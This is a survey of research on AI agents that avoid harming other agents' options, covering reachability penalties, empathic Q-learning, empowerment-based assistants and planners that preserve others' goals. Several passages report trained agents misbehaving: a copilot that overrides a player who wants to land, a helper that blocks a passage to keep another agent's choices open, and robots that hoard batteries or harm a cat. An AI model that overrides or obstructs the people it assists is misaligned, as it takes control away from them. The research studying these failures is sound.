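Suppose the only thing that can change in the kitchen is where the salt is: on the worktop, on the table or on the top shelf. The robot can move it between any two places in one step. The student can move it between the worktop and the table, but she cannot reach the shelf and has no stool. The salt would have stayed on the worktop if the robot had done nothing. With $\gamma_r$ at 1, reachability is simply 1 for a state that an agent can reach and 0 for one that it cannot:

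| State to reach | Robot, salt on worktop | Robot, salt on shelf | Student, salt on worktop | Student, salt on shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt on worktop | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Salt on table | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Salt on top shelf | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Average loss** | | **0** | | **2/3** |

The robot receives no penalty for putting the salt on the shelf. The same formula gives a deviation of two thirds when it uses the student's abilities. Discounting doesn't help much. With $\gamma_r$ at 0.9, the robot's deviation is about 0.03, because the robot would need a step to put the salt back. The deviation would be the same if the robot had moved the salt to the table, where the student can easily reach it. Increasing the penalty's weight would discourage both moves equally.

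Klassen and colleagues also describe a robot that still has a screwdriver when it finishes its work. Keeping the screwdriver may be good for the robot but bad for anyone else who needs it. A penalty that counts only the robot's losses gives the robot no reason to return it.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues later compared the two measures in simulated kitchens. A reward based on the acting agent's own future abilities worked as well as one based on the next agent's, as long as both agents had the same abilities. When their abilities differed, the first reward sometimes failed to prevent side effects that the second prevented.

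The future-task reward, a related method from 2020, is also based on the acting agent's abilities. *Avoiding Side Effects by Considering Future Tasks* reports that, without a baseline to correct for it, this reward can also lead an agent to interfere with irreversible actions by others. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied attainable utility preservation beyond small grids, to large worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, using a single random auxiliary reward. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still defines the original method by the agent's own abilities but extends it to arbitrary scoring functions.

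### Turner's discussion of impact on others

Turner, writing as TurnTrout, discussed in blog posts how events affect agents differently. *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019) argued against measuring impact by how much the world changes. Rearranging stars that nobody will ever reach would be an enormous change, but it would not matter to anyone. On this view, an impact on an agent is a change in how well it can achieve its goals.

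*Reframing Impact*, a series that Turner began in 2019, includes a part on how agents affect each other (TurnTrout, 2019). How an event affects an agent depends on the agent's capabilities, goals, position and knowledge. If the sea floods a forest, for example, deer become less able to survive there and fish become more able to. Similarly, ore in the hills is of no use to settlers whose tools cannot extract it.

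Turner considered measuring what people can attain, but judged this complicated and measured only the agent's abilities as a proxy. Penalizing every change in what people can attain would also prevent the agent from ever helping them. Penalizing changes in the agent's own abilities has some of the same drawback if those abilities resemble people's.

Turner's main argument for the proxy rested on a conjecture in the series that an agent with the wrong goals tends to cause catastrophes because it gains power, which it can use for almost any goal. If the designer penalizes gains in power, the agent has less reason to take away people's options, even if it knows nothing about them. The argument is much weaker for everyday harm. A robot gains no power by leaving the salt on the top shelf, so a penalty on power gives it no reason to put the salt anywhere else.

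### Empathic Q-learning

*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) introduced a method for an agent to take another agent's welfare into account when it chooses actions. The method is loosely based on the golden rule of treating others as you would like them to treat you. The agent has no access to the other agent's rewards, so it estimates them by calculating how well it would do itself if the two swapped places.

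The method extends deep Q-learning, in which a neural network learns $Q(s,a)$, the return the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A second network, $Q_{\text{emp}}$, learns a mixture of the agent's own value and the other's estimated value, and the agent always chooses the action that this second network rates highest, apart from random exploration. After each action, the agent:

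1. observes its reward $r_t$ and the next state $s_{t+1}$, and updates its ordinary network $Q$;
2. constructs a state $s^{\text{emp}}_{t+1}$, in which it stands where the other agent is and the other stands where it is;
3. uses $Q$ to work out how well it could do from there;
4. trains $Q_{\text{emp}}$ towards a weighted average of the two values.

With $\sigma$ for the *selfishness weight*, the targets for the two networks are

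$$y_t=r_t+\gamma\max_{a}Q(s_{t+1},a),\qquad y^{\text{emp}}_t=\sigma\,y_t+(1-\sigma)\,\gamma\max_{a}Q(s^{\text{emp}}_{t+1},a)$$

At $\sigma=1$ the agent is an ordinary selfish learner. At 0 it considers only what it believes is good for the other.

#### The cat and the batteries

Bussmann and colleagues tested the method in two gridworlds. In the first, a robot shares a room with a cat that moves at random. The robot earns one point for every step it survives, up to 500 steps. When the two collide, whichever was above or to the right harms the other. If the cat is harmed, it leaves the room, and if the robot is harmed, the run ends. The cat is the only danger, so the robot can protect its own score by removing it.

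Suppose the robot's own value is 100 if it moves to a square above the cat, ready to harm it, and 90 if it keeps its distance. If they swapped places after the robot moved in, the robot would be below the cat and in danger, which it values at 40. Swapping places at a distance makes no difference, so the value stays at 90. Ignoring the discount, a robot with $\sigma$ at 0.5 values moving in at 70 and keeping away at 90. It keeps away whenever $\sigma$ is below about 0.83.

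In the experiment, less selfish robots harmed the cat less often. They learned more slowly and did worse at surviving, since the cat remained a danger, but they eventually learned to survive without harming it. Bussmann and colleagues also reduced harm by training an ordinary learner with a penalty of 100 points for harming the cat. That method required the designer to think of the cat in advance, whereas the empathic robot used its own experience of danger.

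In the second gridworld, a robot and a randomly moving human collect nine batteries. For each of them, the first battery they collect is worth 1.0, the second 0.9, the third 0.8, and so on. If the robot takes all nine, the total value is 5.4. If it takes five and the human takes four, the total is 4.0 + 3.4 = 7.4. Bussmann and colleagues measured equality as twice the smaller share divided by the total, which is 0 for the first split and about 0.92 for the second. Equality was highest with $\sigma$ at 0.5. At 1.0 the robot hoarded batteries, and at 0.25 it took fewer than the human.

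These results are averages over only five runs of each method, and the robot relied on hand-written code to build the swapped states, even when the cat was out of its sight. The robot also had only one other agent to consider. For cases with several other agents, Bussmann and colleagues suggested averaging their estimated values, or using the lowest to focus on whoever is worst off.

#### When the other wants something else

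In both gridworlds the robot's guess was right by design, because collisions were bad for the cat as well as the robot, and batteries were worth the same to the human as to the robot. But a robot rewarded for plugging itself into a wall socket may try to help a cat get to the socket if it assumes that the cat would enjoy this too. People also differ, for instance over whether a food is delicious or disgusting.

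Bussmann and colleagues proposed that robots learn which rewards carry over to which agents. Physical harm is bad for most agents, while rewards for a particular task may matter to only one. They also suggested that a robot could infer another agent's goals from its behaviour, or let that agent signal when something has gone badly wrong for it.

Swapping positions doesn't account for different abilities either. When the tall robot imagines standing where the student is, it imagines itself still tall and able to reach the salt. To notice her loss, it would have to estimate what she can do from there and what she wants to do.

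## Protecting or enlarging people's options without knowing their goals, 2017 to 2025

A robot can often tell that it has reduced a person's options even if it doesn't know her goals. For example, if it stacks boxes against the exits of the kitchen she is in, she has fewer options whether she was going to a lecture or to bed. From 2017, several groups proposed agents that protect or enlarge people's options and let them choose their own goals. Most measured options by empowerment or a similar measure.

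### Empowerment as channel capacity

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, took the measure from the theory of communication. They treated an agent's actions as a message, and what its sensors register afterwards as the signal that arrives. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, or the most information that the agent could send through it:

$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(A)} I(A;S'),\qquad I(A;S')=H(S')-H(S'\mid A)$$

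Here $A$ is a sequence of $n$ actions starting in state $s$, and $S'$ is the sensor reading $n$ steps later, though many later authors use the state of the environment for $S'$. $H(S')$ is the uncertainty about the outcome in bits, and $H(S'\mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. The maximum is over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose $A$, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do rather than what it actually does.

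Suppose a student can leave a room by any of four doors, each leading to a different place. Her choice determines where she ends up, so $H(S'\mid A)$ is 0. $H(S')$ is largest when she is equally likely to use each door, so her empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If a robot blocks two of the doors, her empowerment falls to $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. If the robot also gets in her way, so that she goes through the wrong door one time in ten, it falls to about 0.53 bits, even though she can still reach both places.

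Klyubin and colleagues wanted a measure that would suit any agent. They argued that sugar for a bacterium, status for a chimpanzee and money for a person all give the agent more possible actions. They also mentioned the board game Othello, where strategy improved greatly after people discovered that having many available moves helps.

### Robots that preserve human empowerment

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed that robots act to preserve or raise the empowerment of the people around them. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rules that a robot must not injure people or let them come to harm, must obey them, and must protect itself. A robot would struggle to apply a word like "harm", whose meaning even lawyers dispute. To estimate a person's empowerment, it needs a model of what that person can do and perceive, and where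 their actions lead. A dead person has no empowerment and a person at the bottom of a pit has very little, so the robot has a reason to prevent both outcomes without being given a list of dangers.

Many factory robots protect people by shutting down when anyone comes near. That doesn't work when a person needs the robot to move. In The Conversation, Salge gave the example of a care robot that has to catch an old person who falls.

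In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser beam blocks a person's way. The robot can stand in the beam unharmed and let her pass, and her empowerment is highest when it does. Her empowerment is low when the robot stands right beside her, because it obstructs her. When the robot is far away, its exact position makes no difference to her empowerment.

Besides the person's empowerment, Salge and Polani counted the robot's own empowerment and the person's influence over what the robot perceives. That influence keeps the robot within reach and encourages it to respond predictably. But the three are difficult to weigh against each other. If the person's empowerment always came first, the robot could nearly always find some tiny improvement to make to it and would never attend to the other two.

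A robot that looks only a few steps ahead might stop a bullet, but it would treat a restriction that prevents long-term damage, such as an environmental law, as just a loss of options. Salge and Polani therefore thought their method was best suited to preventing immediate obstruction and interference.

### Clearing a path to an unknown destination

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, turned the idea into a training method called assistance via empowerment and tested it with people. The assistant's reward is

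$$R(s_a,s_h)=R_{\text{original}}(s_a,s_h)+c_{\text{emp}}\cdot\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h)$$

where $s_a$ and $s_h$ are the states of the assistant and the person. $R_{\text{original}}$ covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and $c_{\text{emp}}$ sets the weight of the person's empowerment.

In Du and colleagues' first experiment, a simulated person on a grid was trying to reach a goal but was trapped by heavy blocks. The assistant could move the blocks but did not know the goal. It estimated empowerment by simulating 1,000 random sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of different outcomes. The experiment compared this assistant with others that inferred the goal from the person's movements. The table gives the success rates over 100 trials, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

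| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two wrong candidates | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Raises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

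Goal inference failed when the assistant guessed the wrong goal and put a block on the person's actual one. She then waited beside the block, but the assistant learned nothing new from this, so neither made progress. The empowerment assistant avoided this failure but took longer, because it opened up the surroundings in general instead of the route she needed.

Counting outcomes is impractical when positions are continuous, so Du and colleagues used the variance of the final states after random moves instead. Variance is quick to compute, but it can be lower when a person has more options. If someone is equally likely to use either of two exits 20 metres apart, the variance is 100. With four equally likely exits in a row, each 2 metres from the next, it is 5.

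The variance was still useful in a study with 20 people who played Lunar Lander, a difficult video game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 50 rounds with each of two software copilots. Both copilots earned rewards for successful landings but couldn't see the landing site, and one also received a bonus for empowerment. People landed successfully in 33% of rounds with the copilot that received the bonus and 17% with the other. The copilot with the bonus had learned to slow and steady the craft, which gave the player more time to steer. Players also rated their control higher with it (4.7 out of 7, compared with 3.6), although this difference was not significant after a correction for the number of questions.

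When the weight of the bonus, $c_{\text{emp}}$, was too high, the copilot overrode a player who wanted to land and hovered instead, because a craft can go in more directions from the air than from the ground.

### Counting the states another agent can reach

AvE needs a simulator to try out the person's possible moves. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted a helper that could learn from watching. Their helper increases the choice of another agent, the *leader*, whose goal it doesn't know. They estimated choice in three ways:

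- *Discrete choice* is the number of states that the leader might be in after $n$ steps, given its policy.
- *Entropic choice* is the entropy $H(S_{t+n}\mid s_t)$ of the leader's state after $n$ steps, so states that it is unlikely to reach count for less.
- *Immediate choice* is the entropy of the leader's next action.

If each action has only one possible outcome, entropic choice is the empowerment formula with the leader's own policy in place of the best possible spread of choices. If outcomes are random, entropic choice also includes the randomness, which empowerment subtracts, so a leader slipping about on ice could appear to have plenty of choice. Immediate choice takes the least computation but doesn't distinguish having options from being undecided. A leader equally likely to take any of four actions scores 2 bits, while one that takes its favourite of the four 97% of the time, and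 each of the others 1% of the time, scores 0.24 bits.

In a small test on a grid, the leader wanted an apple behind a door that stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. The helper held the door open if it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future. In another test, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a dead-end passage. Some helpers that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance to preserve the leader's choice of places to go, since a dead end offers few, and so kept it from the apple. Helpers with a longer horizon and a high discount factor stayed out of the way. AvE behaved well in both tests only when it looked exactly two steps ahead.

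Franzmeyer and colleagues used immediate choice in larger environments. In a foraging game where two agents must stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, the helper did about as well as one that shared the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers using immediate choice protected the leader from pursuers better than helpers that lost points whenever the leader was caught. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggested that choice was easier to learn from because it changes at every step, while captures are rare.

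Another experiment used a helper that distributed three kinds of resources between two consumers with different tastes. Consumers failed to get what they wanted in about 8% of attempts, roughly the same as with a helper trained on their actual preferences. When resources were distributed at random, they failed in 34% of attempts. However, the leaders and consumers in all these experiments were programs.

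### Effective empowerment

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced the influence that a person could have with the influence she has when she behaves as she normally does. They called this *effective empowerment*:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,I(a^H_t;\,s^+\mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the policies of the human and the robot, $a^H_t$ is the human's action at time $t$, and $s^+$ is a randomly chosen later state, with sooner ones more likely.

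To estimate this, neural networks learn to distinguish states that really followed a situation from states taken from elsewhere. One network's prediction takes account of the person's action and another's does not. The difference between the predictions estimates

$$\log\frac{P(s^+\mid s,a^H)}{P(s^+\mid s)}$$

and becomes the robot's reward. Suppose a pot of soup is finished later in 20% of all cases, but in 80% of cases where the cook adds an onion now. If she adds the onion and the soup is finished, the estimate is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. The robot earns more if it arranges the kitchen so that her actions make this much difference, for instance by bringing plates in time.

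In the trapped-person task with two blocks, the method learned more slowly than AvE but eventually did as well. With five, seven or ten blocks, it did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues then tested the method in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, with a simulated cook trained to imitate recorded human play. The scores below are the rewards the assistant and cook earned together in three kitchens.

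| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant learned to follow the cook's lead. It waited until she had put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to it, although a second pot was nearly full.

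Myers and colleagues also proved a link between effective empowerment and reward. If the robot looks far enough ahead,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{e}\,J$$

where $J$ is the average reward that the person achieves and $\beta$ is how reliably she picks better actions. Higher empowerment therefore guarantees a higher minimum for $J$. But $J$ is an average over all the goals the person might have, and the proof assumes that these are spread evenly over the possible states. It says nothing about how well the robot serves someone with one particular goal.

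### Coding assistants that stop at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied effective empowerment to assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often start well, then make an assumption the programmer didn't intend and continue for many lines. Ellis and colleagues trained theirs to write only predictable code and leave the next real decision to the programmer.

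A predictable piece of text tells you little about where a program is going, so the programmer exerts little influence by typing it. The training method takes an existing program, cuts it at a random point and asks a language model $\hat\pi$ how likely the following text is. It then trains the assistant on the longest continuation that stays below a threshold of surprise $\eta$:

$$i^{*}=\max\{\,i:\;-\log_2\hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i}\mid \ell_{1:n})<\eta\,\}$$

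Here $\ell_{1:n}$ is the text so far and $i$ is the length of the continuation in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. With $\eta$ at 0.32, the whole continuation must have a probability above about 0.8. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.4, the first three together have a probability of 0.91 but all four have 0.36, so the training example stops after three tokens.

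In simulations on 554 programming problems, the language model Gemma 3 played the programmer. It solved 17.6% of the problems with a Llama 3.1 assistant trained this way, compared with 7.0% with the best other version of the assistant.

Ellis and colleagues then ran a study with 18 people, who used the new assistant and an untrained one that could suggest at most 20 tokens. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which was which. The threshold was looser than in the simulations ($\eta=4$, or a probability of at least one in 16), because participants in a pilot study had tended to prefer it.

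| | Trained for empowerment | Untrained, at most 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |

The results support the idea that people like an assistant that stops at the right time. They are weaker evidence for empowerment in particular, because the preferred assistant also interrupted less often and wrote less each time. Participants rejected over 90% of the suggestions from both assistants. The problems were short programming exercises, which differ from most professional work.

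### Which options matter

Predictability is only a rough guide to influence. The name a programmer gives a variable may be hard to predict, but it usually doesn't affect what the program does. Empowerment has the same weakness, as Klyubin and colleagues recognised from the start. If a creature that lives in darkness can produce a flash and see it, the flash adds to its empowerment whether or not it is useful.

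A robot that maximises a person's empowerment could make the wrong choice. A panel with 1,024 settings for the colour of a lamp gives a student 10 bits of empowerment, while a choice of four doors gives her 2. If the robot can connect only one of them, it will connect the lamp, even if she doesn't care about its colour and needs to leave. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proved that such a mistake can be arbitrarily large. In random simulated environments, empowerment was correlated with a measure based on the goals people can attain, but the two agreed on the best state only about half the time.

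Effective empowerment is only a partial answer, because it excludes lamp settings that the student never uses but also excludes a fire exit she has never used. A designer could instead decide which outcomes count. Salge and Polani noted that a robot that considers only a person's position will protect her mobility, while one that considers her view will also protect what she can see. Choosing these outcomes requires some knowledge of what matters to people, but not a full list of their goals.

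Another objection is that people can consider only a limited number of options. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) criticises the empowerment literature for leaving out bounded rationality, meaning the limits on people's ability to find the best choice. If an assistant offers 64 plans and the student has time to read eight, her empowerment is 6 bits in theory but closer to 3 in practice.

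The Lunar Lander study is some evidence that empowerment can still help people with limited attention, since the steadier craft was easier to fly. Ellis and colleagues took the programmer's attention into account in one of their tests. Each correct program scored $0.999^{\,0.1r+0.5w}$, where $r$ is the number of tokens the programmer read and $w$ is the number they wrote. A solution that took 1,000 tokens of reading and 200 of writing scores about 0.82. Their assistant also came first on this measure, although they had not trained it to do so. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) goes further and designs assistance around what a person can evaluate.

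Empowerment also counts every reachable state equally, so an assistant that maximizes it can oppose a person who wants to give up options. Myers and colleagues point out that having a child limits a couple's freedom to travel, yet an assistant shouldn't prevent people from having children. The hovering copilot and the helper in front of the dead end made smaller versions of this mistake. Looking further ahead corrected the helper, and a lower weight corrected the copilot, but both corrections depended on the researchers knowing what success looked like. Du and colleagues suggested combining empowerment with goal inference, so that an assistant helps with a person's goal when it is clear and otherwise keeps their options open.

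### Penalising losses or also rewarding gains

A designer can use empowerment to protect people's options or to enlarge them. Let $r$ be the acting agent's reward for its task, $\mathcal{E}$ a person's empowerment after the agent acts, $\mathcal{E}_0$ her empowerment if it had done nothing, and $\beta$ a weight. The two aims are then

$$\text{protecting: } r-\beta\max\{0,\;\mathcal{E}_0-\mathcal{E}\},\qquad \text{enlarging: } r+\beta\,(\mathcal{E}-\mathcal{E}_0)$$

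Suppose the robot has to put away some boxes in the room with four open doors. There are four more doors behind heavy furniture. With $\beta$ at 4, the totals are:

| Robot's choice | Task reward | Student's empowerment | Protecting | Enlarging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack the boxes against two of the open doors | 10 | 1 bit | 6 | 6 |
| Carry the boxes to a storeroom | 8 | 2 bits | 8 | 8 |
| Carry them away and clear the other four doors | 5 | 3 bits | 5 | 9 |

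Without either term, the robot would block the doors. Protection sends it to the storeroom, and enlargement has it rearrange the furniture too.

The argument for protecting people's options rather than enlarging them is that nobody asked the robot to move the furniture, which someone may have put there to keep out a draught or keep a child away from the stairs. The extra work also lowers the owner's task score by 3 points, and there may always be another door to clear. A robot that only protects options can be wrong about what people value and still do little damage, because its worst mistake is usually to avoid a harmless change.

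Protecting the leader's options also removes the helper's incentive to block the passage. The leader would have entered the dead end even if the helper had done nothing, so the leader's loss of choice there doesn't count against the helper, and the helper gains nothing by keeping the leader out.

Increasing one person's options can reduce someone else's. Salge and Polani observed that if one agent has full control over something in a shared environment, the other has none. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies bystanders who lose influence in this way, and counts a fall in their empowerment as a loss of agency.

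The main argument for enlarging people's options is that protecting the options they have doesn't help people who are already trapped. The person surrounded by blocks in Du and colleagues' experiment had almost no empowerment to lose, so a robot that only protected it could leave her there without penalty. Asimov's first law also forbids a robot from letting people come to harm through inaction. An assistant designed only to avoid reducing its user's options would have no reason to help.

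Because empowerment is logarithmic, an extra possible outcome adds more of it for people who have fewer. If someone can only stay where she is, an exit gives her a second possible outcome and raises her empowerment from 0 to 1 bit. For someone with eight possible outcomes, a ninth adds only 0.17 bits. A robot that tries to increase empowerment and has time to help only one of them would therefore free the trapped person.

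None of the four assistance methods was published with a test against an agent penalised only for losses, so the choice between protecting and enlarging people's options rests mostly on these arguments. They favour enlarging options when an assistant's user has asked for help and can tell it to stop. Protection is the safer default for a robot with a task of its own, but the trapped person is a serious exception. A designer could handle this exception by capping the reward for helping, as some later work does, or by rewarding gains only for people whose empowerment is close to zero. Under the second rule, the robot would clear the blocks around her but not move the furniture.

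## Plans that leave other agents' goals reachable, 2021 to 2022

Empowerment counts every outcome equally, whether or not anyone wants it. A designer who has some idea what people might want can instead list those goals and have the robot check that people could still reach them. Klassen and colleagues developed this approach in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* for symbolic planning, in which an agent reasons with explicit statements about the world instead of learning from rewards.

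In symbolic planning, a state is a set of facts, called *fluents*, that are each true or false, such as "the fridge is open". Each action has preconditions that must hold before an agent can take it, and it makes some facts true and others false. The goal is a set of facts that must be true at the end, and a *plan* is a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. Most facts do not appear in the goal, so an ordinary planner may leave them true or false.

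### Changed facts, lost goals and broken policies

Klassen and colleagues define three kinds of side effect:

- A *fluent side effect* is a change in a fact that the goal did not ask for.
- A *goal side effect* occurs when another agent could have reached a goal before the plan, but afterwards no sequence of its own actions reaches it.
- A *policy side effect* occurs when another agent could have reached a goal by following a particular policy, but afterwards that policy no longer works.

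If the kitchen robot moves the salt from the worktop to the table, it changes two facts, because the salt is no longer on the worktop and is now on the table. The student can still season her soup, but a policy of taking the salt from the worktop fails. Moving the salt to the top shelf also changes two facts, but then she cannot season her soup. The two moves would be equally bad if judged by the number of facts changed.

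If no sequence of the student's actions leads to the goal, then no policy of hers can reach it, so a lost goal always implies a broken policy. But her usual policy can break while another way to the goal remains.

Protecting policies is therefore stricter than protecting goals. It saves others the effort of making a new plan and helps people who don't know that anything has changed. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)* (2021), Klassen and McIlraith checked whether the other agent could still carry out a fixed list of actions from beginning to end. That test can count help as harm. If the student's first step is to fetch the salt from the cupboard and the robot has already fetched it, her list fails immediately. The 2022 version turns the list into a policy that skips any steps she no longer needs.

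To compare plans, the designer writes a list $H$ of goals, each paired with an agent $i$ that might pursue it, and gives each pair a weight $w$. The score of a plan $\pi$ is the total weight of the goals it puts out of reach:

$$\text{GSE}(\pi)=\sum_{(G,i)\in H} w(G,i)\cdot\mathbb{1}\big[\text{agent } i \text{ cannot reach } G \text{ after } \pi\big]$$

The score for policy side effects has the same form, with a policy in place of the agent. A lower score is better for both. The list includes only goals that the agent could reach at the start, so freeing someone who is already trapped does not improve a plan's score.

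### The truck and the animals

Klassen and colleagues illustrate the scores with a small grid they call the Canadian wildlife domain. A robot truck has to drive to a factory, but it leaks oil on every cell it touches, and animals cannot enter oily cells. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain, so there are three possible goals. Each goal has one policy, the route the animal would normally take.

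If the truck drives straight to the factory, the oil cuts the animals off from all three goals. The truck can also clean up to three cells along the way, but it would have to clean four to keep every goal reachable. With every weight at 1, its main choices are:

| Truck's plan | Goals lost | Policies broken |
|---|---|---|
| Drive straight there without cleaning | 3 | 3 |
| Clean cells so that the beaver can reach the tree and the raccoon can reach the fountain | 1 | 2 |
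| Clean cells so that the beaver can reach both the tree and the wood | 1 | 1 |

In the second plan, the beaver can no longer reach the wood, which also breaks its policy for getting there. The raccoon can still reach the fountain, but only by a different route, so its policy is broken too. The two cleaning plans preserve goals equally well and differ only in their policy scores.

#### What the weights mean

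The weights can represent uncertainty about what others will want. Suppose the next animal to move has a 60% chance of being the raccoon heading for the fountain, a 30% chance of being the beaver heading for the tree, and a 10% chance of being the beaver heading for the wood. Each plan's score is then the probability that the next animal will be unable to reach its goal. The plan that gives up the fountain scores 0.6 and the plan that gives up the wood scores 0.1, so the truck should give up the wood.

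The weights can also reflect how important it is to keep a goal open, even if nobody is expected to pursue it. If the beaver's access to wood has a weight of 5 and the other two goals have weights of 1, the truck should give up the fountain instead. Weighting by importance lets a designer put something like a fire exit first, even though people use it so rarely that weighting by probability would give it almost no protection.

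### Turning the problem into ordinary planning

To minimise these scores, Klassen and colleagues converted each problem into one that existing planners could solve, in which every action has a cost and the best plan has the lowest total cost. The conversion builds on Keyder and Geffner's *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (2009), which deals with *soft goals*, goals that a planner may leave unachieved for a penalty. In Keyder and Geffner's tests, the best ordinary planner solved 78 of the converted problems, while the best specialised planner solved 71 of the originals.

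In the converted problem, the planner does the following:

1. It finds actions that achieve the acting agent's own goal. These cost nothing.
2. It takes a special action that ends the acting agent's turn.
3. It goes through the list of things to protect and marks each one. A tick is free but requires that the plan has preserved the item. A cross is always possible for goals and policies, but costs the item's weight.

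A plan is complete only when every item has a mark, so the optimal complete plan has the lowest side-effect score. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues proved in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* that the converted problems have the same optimal plans as the originals.

The planner's test depends on what the designer wants to protect. For a fact, the planner compares the fact's current value with its initial one. For a policy, it works backwards from the other agent's goal to find what must be true for the remaining steps to succeed, then checks whether those conditions hold.

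Goals take more work to check because the planner must determine whether any route to them still exists. It saves a copy of the state the truck would leave behind, then searches for actions that would get the beaver to the tree. If it finds them, it ticks that goal, restores the saved state and tries the next goal. The plan that gives up the wood gets ticks for the tree and the fountain and a cross for the wood, at a total cost of 1.

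### Experiments

Klassen and colleagues tested the method on the wildlife problem and on problems they adapted from three standard planning benchmarks. In the first, aircraft carry passengers. In the second, robots paint floor tiles and cannot stand on a tile once it is painted. In the third, hoists move crates into storage. The researchers chose these domains because the agents could seriously interfere with each other.

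The table adds up their results for ten problems, with all weights at 1. They did not report every count for every method.

| What the planner minimises | Facts changed | Policies broken, out of 52 | Goals lost, out of 27 | Planning time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its own task (standard planning) | 77 | 40 | 6 | 0.4 to 0.5 s |
| Changed facts | 50 | 33 | 4 | 6.2 to 20.2 s |
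| Broken policies | not reported | 11 | not reported | 4.9 to 10.4 s |
| Lost goals | not reported | not reported | 1 | 14.1 to 97.2 s |

Changing fewer facts did little to protect the other agents' goals. In the wildlife problem, the number of changes fell from 17 to 13, but the animals still lost all three goals. In one of the painting problems, it fell from 6 to 2, but the plan left another robot unable to reach a goal that the standard plan had left reachable. Planning that accounted for the other agents' goals or policies worked much better. The side effects that remained were unavoidable, because the planners had found the lowest possible scores.

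The evidence that these plans protect other agents' goals is limited, however. Standard planning lost no goals in seven of the ten problems, which left nothing to improve, and three of the six losses came from the wildlife problem, which Klassen and colleagues had designed to show the effect. They said it was difficult to draw conclusions about the number of side effects because so much depended on the domain.

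The method also scaled badly. In one storage problem, the conversion took 0.9 seconds. Klassen and colleagues then added two irrelevant copies of each non-agent object, and the conversion took about 50 seconds because the program wrote out every possible action for every object. The time needed to plan to protect policies rose from 5.7 to 159.3 seconds.

Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2025), in *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, found similar difficulties on a much larger benchmark. They used a comparable conversion to minimise changed facts, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. A standard planner solved 948 of the 1,847 problems before the conversion and at most 138 after it. A rougher method, which penalises the agent for each change as it happens, solved up to 893. However, it penalises a robot for opening a door even if the robot closes the door afterwards.

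Pozanco and colleagues also addressed a weakness in the original objective. Since the acting agent's own actions cost nothing in the converted problem, the truck would make any detour, however long, to save the least important goal on the list. They instead minimised

$$c(\pi)+\omega\cdot D(\pi)$$

where $c(\pi)$ is the cost of the plan's actions, $D(\pi)$ is the number of facts that differ from the initial state, and $\omega$ sets how much each change matters. In a problem about satellites, the cheapest plan cost 9 and changed eight facts. With a high $\omega$, the planner found one that cost 12 and changed three. The same trade-off would be useful for lost goals, but $D$ counts only facts and does not consider who needs them.

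### Assumptions

#### The agent acts first and others act afterwards

The method assumes that the acting agent finishes before anyone else begins. If others started sooner, counting changes from the initial state would again give the robot a reason to undo what people are doing.

Judging a plan by its final state also misses temporary side effects. Klassen and McIlraith give the example of a robot that leaves the front door open while it goes out for groceries and locks it on its return. The final state is fine, but a burglar could have walked in while the robot was out. They propose adding up the changes at every step of the plan, but do not develop a way to compute plans on that basis.

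The score also covers only the next goal that somebody pursues. The planner restores the saved state after testing each goal, so it never checks whether others could achieve their goals one after another. Suppose there are two eggs in the fridge and two students who each want one. If the robot uses one egg, either student could still get the remaining egg, so the robot has caused no goal side effect, even though only one student can get an egg.

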